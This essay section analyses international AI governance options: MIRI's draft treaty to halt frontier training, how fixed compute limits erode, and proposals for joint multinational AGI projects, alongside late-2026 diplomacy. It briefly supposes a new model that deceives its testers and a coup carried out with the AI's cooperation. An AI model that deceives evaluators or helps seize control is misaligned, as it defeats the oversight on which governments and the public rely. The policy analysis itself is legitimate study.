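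## An international halt

An international halt would replace Plan A's moving ceiling with a fixed one, so that nobody trained a more powerful AI. The AI Futures Project calls this option Plan S. The most detailed version is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025. They think AI companies are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before building it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

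### The draft agreement

The draft limits the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), basic steps of computer arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
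| Further training of a finished model | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Chips must be in a monitored facility |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit of 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, starting with GPT-4. Under the halt, companies could keep running their existing models, and regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

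An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres and update the limits, but either government could veto its decisions. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters under monitoring. An appendix to the draft gives a less optimistic timetable:

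| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The smallest clusters would miss the deadline by at least eight months, but they could not finish a prohibited run much sooner than that anyway.

The draft also restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across many small sites, new methods of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Governments would have to punish people who did banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies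 employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this monitoring practical, although millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI.

States that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored computing from member countries. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, including those of a member that cheated, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed.

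The consensus rule weakens enforcement against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's unanimous approval, so either country could block one on its own territory. In 1946 Moscow wanted to keep its veto over punishment, and this draft also gives Washington and Beijing a veto over some inspections. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites. But if one of them was determined to cheat, the other would have to rely on much the same threat of sabotage as under MAIM.

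### How a fixed limit erodes

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker whenever researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years at that rate, a training run can match one that used 3ᵗ times as much computation with the original methods.

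Over ten years the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. The limit would lose much of its effect long before then. After one year a legal run could produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, and after just over two years it would match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today.

To keep restricting AI's abilities as tightly, governments would have to cut the limits by two-thirds every year. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two in two years. One H100 has roughly the capacity of three to ten home computers, so within about five years a single home computer would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

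The result depends heavily on the yearly factor. If efficiency doubled each year, the ten-year gain would be about 1,000-fold, and if it quadrupled, the gain would be more than a million-fold. The 2024 estimate may already be too low, because METR found that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. If algorithms in particular were improving that fast, efficiency would grow ninefold each year, and the 59,000-fold gain would take five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided a 7.2-fold gain by itself.

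The draft's main response is the ban on research. If enforcement reduced the yearly gain to 20%, a legal run would be only about six times as effective after ten years. Approved runs could use only methods on an official list, and the technical body would test the resulting models to see whether the limits needed to change. Its director could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

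The draft's commentary presents the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but the rule also lets either government block a proposal to tighten them. Because the limits weaken as algorithms improve, a deadlock in the Council would in effect loosen them.

An American court could also strike down the research ban. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. If a court rejected a similar rule for AI, inspectors could still count every chip, but the training limits would start to erode at roughly the old rate.

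Scher and colleagues thought their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. The draft would allow companies to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore mainly need to distinguish running a model from training one, which they could do by slowing the connections between chips. An advance of the kind they warned about has probably begun, since AI was already speeding up AI research by late 2026. If a halt began now, inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on, which slower connections would not reveal.

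### Finding the political will

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published the following May, says that political will for a policy is often lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't". It suggests that a near miss, a surge of public support or a better understanding among officials of the danger could change governments' minds.

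MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids. They could then set up secure lines between senior officials, warn each other of major training runs, and test inspection methods together before agreeing on limits. These early steps are much easier to agree on than the halt because none of them requires either country to give up its position in the race.

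The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of alarming incident MIRI had in mind, but it led only to a lawsuit and company pauses of a few weeks. A halt would probably take a much worse incident, or several. If the halt worked, there would be fewer incidents to remind voters why they had supported it.

### How long a halt could last

The AI Futures Project sympathises with Plan S but does not recommend it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, its reasons are that a halt would be unstable and hard to win support for. The project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race, perhaps in worse political conditions.

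Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that an international slowdown or pause would break down or become badly impaired within five years. If that happened after three years of Plan A, he argues, researchers would at least have had three years of help from improving AI systems, whereas three years of Plan S would have given them time but much less useful work.

Friedman reports that the project's estimate for Plan A over ten years is about 48%. Together, the two figures imply that most of the risk comes early. A deal that survived the first five years would have only a 13 to 20% chance of failing in the next five. If the risk stayed at that lower level, the deal would have a 21 to 29% chance of lasting 30 years. These are rough judgements, and Lifland suspects that a halt would be less stable than Plan A. Still, they suggest that a halt lasting decades is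 unlikely but far from impossible.

Supporters of Plan S answer that a simple rule is easier to keep. Under Plan A, regulators have to decide repeatedly whether a stronger system is safe, and one mistake could be fatal, while under a halt they only have to say no. Lifland accepts that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong. Supporters also point to human cloning, which the world has largely avoided for decades. But cloning never offered governments a large military or economic advantage, so they had less reason to cheat than they would with AI.

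A halt might also be worthwhile even if everyone expected it to end. Lifland's preferred version of Plan S would stop progress for at least three to five years while governments planned how to continue. Progress would then resume more slowly than under Plan A. Scher and colleagues agree that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they are not confident it would be long enough.

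If a temporary halt collapses, the danger depends partly on how many chips companies made during it. The draft allows production to continue so that people can benefit from existing AI. It lets the Council limit production to prevent stockpiling, but only if both governments agree. Without such a limit, hardware would build up as it does in Plan A, and the race after a collapse could be faster than the one the halt interrupted.

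Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, disagrees with Lifland about what better AI would contribute to safety. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. If he is right, a world that followed Plan A for three years would be closer to superintelligence without being much better prepared for it. If better AI does help with safety, delaying it would also delay that help. Soares nevertheless thinks trying Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

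### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Some supporters of a halt want governments to destroy many of the existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories, and the machines that print the smallest circuits, so that the halt would be harder to break. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to develop superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to notice and intervene.

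This would do much to solve the commitment problem. A new president can cancel a promise in a day but cannot rebuild a chip industry during one term. The supply chain is also concentrated enough to make the idea practical. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

That concentration also creates a political difficulty, because Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to give up some of their most valuable industry for a bargain between two larger powers. The same factories make processors for phones and other computers, so the economic losses would extend well beyond AI. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided that the extra warning time was not clearly worth losing all the services that run on them. They think governments can track chips well enough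 to leave them in use.

A ban on new AI chips would be a milder option. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the stock would shrink without anyone destroying working equipment. Governments would have some time to change their minds, but they would have to keep the ban in place for several years before it offered much protection.

Dismantling the industry would make any hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be small while the industry existed, but it might have the best AI hardware in the world once the rest had been destroyed. If its researchers made their algorithms 30 times more efficient, those chips would do the work of three million. Governments would therefore need to find nearly all the existing chips before dismantling the factories, and keep enforcing the research ban afterwards.

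### Covert projects

The draft estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could reach the training limit in about three hours if they were all in one place. Superintelligence would take far more than one such run, but a covert project could repeat it and improve its methods while everyone else had stopped. A site that large is hard to hide from satellites, so a careful cheater would spread the chips out, which slows training.

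NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects China to sign an AI agreement and cheat. It argues that American companies would mostly obey the rules because courts enforce them, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China had to obey them. NIPP adds that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. As evidence, NIPP cites Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's cheating on arms control.

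This is a good reason to reject an agreement that relies on trust, but Scher and colleagues do not propose one. They expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, and their proposal offers whistleblowers protection and asylum because intelligence agencies will miss some violations. NIPP's more difficult objection is that arms control works by counting weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Counting chips partly answers this, since large training runs need thousands of them. It does not help against a few researchers looking for a new approach to AI on ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues concede would be hard to detect.

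### The cost to users and investors

People could keep using the AI services they had when the halt began, so most would lose future improvements rather than something they relied on. Since a majority of Americans already think AI is advancing too fast, many voters might accept this loss at first. Pressure to resume development would probably grow as people blamed the halt for depriving them of medical treatments and economic growth. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among the main drawbacks of a halt.

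Investors would lose more, and sooner, because the value of AI companies depends heavily on models they have not yet built. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would give up the American lead. Governments could buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to monitored sites. These measures would compensate owners for their hardware but not for the profits they had expected from better AI. The companies would have strong reasons to support a candidate who promised to end the halt.

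### A government that wants to leave

A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

These terms would be a serious obstacle for a small state, but it is hard to imagine enforcing them against the United States or China. A US president who wanted to restart the race would be very unlikely to ship the country's AI chips abroad first. China would then have to decide whether to attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country. Scher and colleagues admit that even North Korea, a far weaker state, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

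They suggest stronger barriers that the two governments could add. Each could install switches that could permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences, or the main data centres could be in third countries. These barriers resemble the safeguards in Plan A, and the injured side would again have to be willing to use them. It might be more willing under a halt, provided the economy had not grown as dependent on AI.

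### Deciding when to resume

The draft has no expiry date and does not define when the halt should end. The parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, but could change its basic terms only with the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending the halt: a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They add that leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

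No experiment during the halt could fully meet the second condition, because nobody would have a superintelligence to test. Researchers would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems, and experts who disagree about the danger now would probably also disagree about that evidence. Every extra condition would give someone another reason to wait. The country that was behind might also prefer to wait until it had caught up, regardless of the evidence.

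A halt that continues until both governments agree to end it protects against a hasty restart, but a government that loses patience can only withdraw or cheat. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A halt that expired on a fixed date unless both sides renewed it would avoid a permanent deadlock, but either side could then restart the race by refusing to renew.

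Agreeing before the halt began on the conditions for ending it would help, since neither government would yet know which of them would benefit from delay. One condition Scher and colleagues propose is a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI with due caution. Governments would have to decide who controlled that project before they could safely end the halt.

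## A project shared by several states

Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end in a globally monitored project, but a group of states could also start a joint project without a halt. The members would pool money, chips and researchers, and stop anyone else on their territory from training equally powerful models. Supporters hope this would end the race between members and keep any single government from controlling superintelligence.

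### Three designs

An early proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), calls for a guarded facility in a neutral country, such as Singapore, that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that MIRI's draft treaty later used. The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. The paper sets aside the question of whether governments would agree. Since its publication, companies have trained many models above the limit, so a consortium founded now would have to shut down or absorb a large industry.

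Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would start with a smaller group of nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, and members would need permission to train any other model above 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but wants a concrete plan ready in case a sudden political change makes governments want one.

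A third design, also from 2026, combines shared facilities with deterrence by sabotage. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites. Its executive would at first have strong powers, like the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of recent enemies after the Second World War. About 30% of member states, acting together, could switch the computers off. As in MAIM, the sites would be far from cities, and a state could bomb them as a last resort. States would get back more of the compute as the danger passed.

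### How Intelsat reduced American control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States could have built a system alone in the early 1960s. But President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and his officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries.

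Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so at least some European members had to agree. If talks stalled for 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets and launches, and the United States and those three countries could then approve them without European support.

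European governments had considered a rival system, but their technology was not good enough. They accepted American control in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. Those talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
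| Check on American power | Important decisions needed another 12.5% of votes | No American majority | Major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who runs the work | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 | One or more AI companies |
| Permanent terms | Talks from 1969 | In force | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

The United States had expected to lose its dominant position, and by 1973 it had most of what it wanted. It had used its early control to choose satellites in high, fixed orbits, which suited poorer countries because they worked with simple ground stations. The system covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Breaking the promise to renegotiate would also have lost the United States some of the goodwill the system was meant to build.

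The other members had good reasons to stay. They received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology, and after 1973 they had more say in decisions. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began only in 1971 and remained small. Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellites for more than a decade, until regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

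This sequence worked because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Its proposed deadline makes this worse. If the talks on permanent terms came five years after AGI, the United States might no longer need the other members by the time they asked it to give up votes. A treaty that reduced the American share on fixed dates before AGI would partly avoid this problem, but Washington would be less likely to sign it.

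### What the votes would decide

Under Forethought's proposal, the eight other founders would share 15% of the equity. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept the rules, including non-members, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's values and when to release a model.

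The founders would hold 67% of the equity, so together they could pass a major decision without anyone else. Any four of the nine could block one. However, companies that bought equity would get no votes. If only the other 77% counted, the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or about 68%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. This would be the case both before anyone bought the 23% and if companies bought all of it. The rule that four founders can block a decision would then be the only check on the United States, and Forethought includes that rule in its summary but not in its draft treaty. Lawyers could easily fix this, but until they do, the 52% figure is a poor guide to who controls the project.

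Suppose a new model deceives its testers. Five founders want to stop training, and the United States wants to continue because China is close behind. The five could block the model's release, because release counts as a major decision. But pausing training is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could continue unless the project's safety policy already required a pause. The policy would need a two-thirds vote, so the founders would do best to agree on the warning signs before they saw any.

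The five could also use the kill switches that Forethought wants every founder's leaders to have. Forethought does not specify how many founders would have to agree. If each of the nine independently had a 5% chance a year of wanting to shut the project down without good reason, and any one could do so alone, there would be a 37% chance each year of an unjustified shutdown. If three had to agree, close to the 30% in the third design, the chance would be less than 1%, but two governments that correctly saw a danger could not stop the project.

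### Whether the largest member could leave

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States. An American president could withdraw from the treaty, as presidents have done with several nuclear agreements, or send troops to take over the data centres.

Forethought's main safeguards are the kill switches and placing the other half of the computers in other founding countries. It also suggests encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures would make a sudden takeover harder, if engineers can make them work. But the chips must be able to use the weights while a model is running, so dividing the weights protects stored copies better than working ones. The switches would also have no effect on chips that American companies owned outside the project.

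America's partners could refuse to supply new chips or the machines that make them. This gives them more leverage than they had over satellites, where the United States hardly depended on foreign technology. But an embargo would not turn off chips already installed, and Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on its partners once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The threat would therefore weaken as the project went on, and would be weakest when the United States was most tempted to leave.

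The promise of shared returns gives the United States a reason to stay only if its share is worth more than acting alone. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 40% chance of building safe AGI alone and cares only about its share of the benefits. It should accept 52% of the benefits only if the shared project's chance of success is above 0.40/0.52, or about 77%. Forethought replies that a small fraction of an enormous benefit is still enormous. If 52% were almost as good as 100%, any chance of success above about 40% would be enough. This argument is persuasive for wealth but much less so for military power, because a country's security depends on its strength relative to others.

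A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than before. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it has room to slow down at dangerous moments. If its data centres were ten times the usual size, the American half alone would be five times the usual size, and a president who kept it running could restart the race from there. Building on this scale would also be a problem at home. Forethought suggests that governments could waive environmental rules and get around zoning difficulties, but American towns used these rules to stop data centres in 2026.

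### The countries left out

Forethought excludes Taiwan from the founders, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make China more likely to join. China could become an ordinary member. Even if it bought all of the 23% of equity for sale and received its share of the 10% set aside for countries, which would be less than one percentage point, it would hold about 24% and could not block a major decision alone.

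Countries that stayed out but did not train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. A country with no AI industry would probably gain. China would have to give up its own frontier models for a minority share in a project led by its main rival, and it might see the offer as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make the American lead permanent. The sovereignty promise also faces the commitment problem.

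China could respond by racing or by sabotaging the project. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that a consortium would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country would be, because it would have more military power and could control the whole chip supply chain. That strength might deter an attack on a finished project, but it would also give China a reason to act before the consortium was ready.

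MAGIC would reduce this danger by inviting every country, but wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule out a shared project. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting all countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. The other countries would then have to trust those few, which wide membership was meant to avoid.

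### Seizure by insiders

Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country is, because each member would insist on checks against the others. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project, the chance that at least six would want to is less than 0.01%. This protection works only if the member governments' votes actually control the AI, because a coup from within the project would need the cooperation of the engineers or the AI itself rather than that of six governments.

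The draft treaty would forbid building an AI loyal to one person or country, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to detect hidden loyalties. In the third design, states could still bomb the facilities if the organisation fell into the wrong hands. That check does not depend on the organisation's honesty, but it brings back the risk of a mistaken attack, which Mazarr saw in MAIM.

### The Manchester Compact and the US-China talks

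None of the main diplomatic efforts under way in late 2026 would create a shared project. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
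4. AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In 2027 Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham hopes its members will sign the compact at a summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before then. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Governments could therefore agree to independent checks before anyone knows how to make them reliable.

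The United States and China have begun to communicate a little more about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", but the two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly identical. President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating limits on superintelligence.

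US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks would also cover how to test models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

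Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two governments also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

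These agreements cover principles and communication, and leave each government in charge of its own AI. A country could sign the Manchester Compact and still let its companies train any model they liked, because "humans must always retain control" does not specify which humans. But in a shared project, foreign governments could sometimes overrule Washington on what to build or release. Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, is very unlikely to accept that.

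Even a president who wanted a shared project would need time to negotiate it. Intelsat's interim agreements came two years after Congress passed the law behind them, and Forethought expects that allies with more bargaining power could slow talks on AI. If a two-year process began at the start of 2027, it would end at the start of 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Common testing standards and a working incident channel could shorten the talks, because governments would already have ways to judge whether a model is dangerous and warn each other about it.
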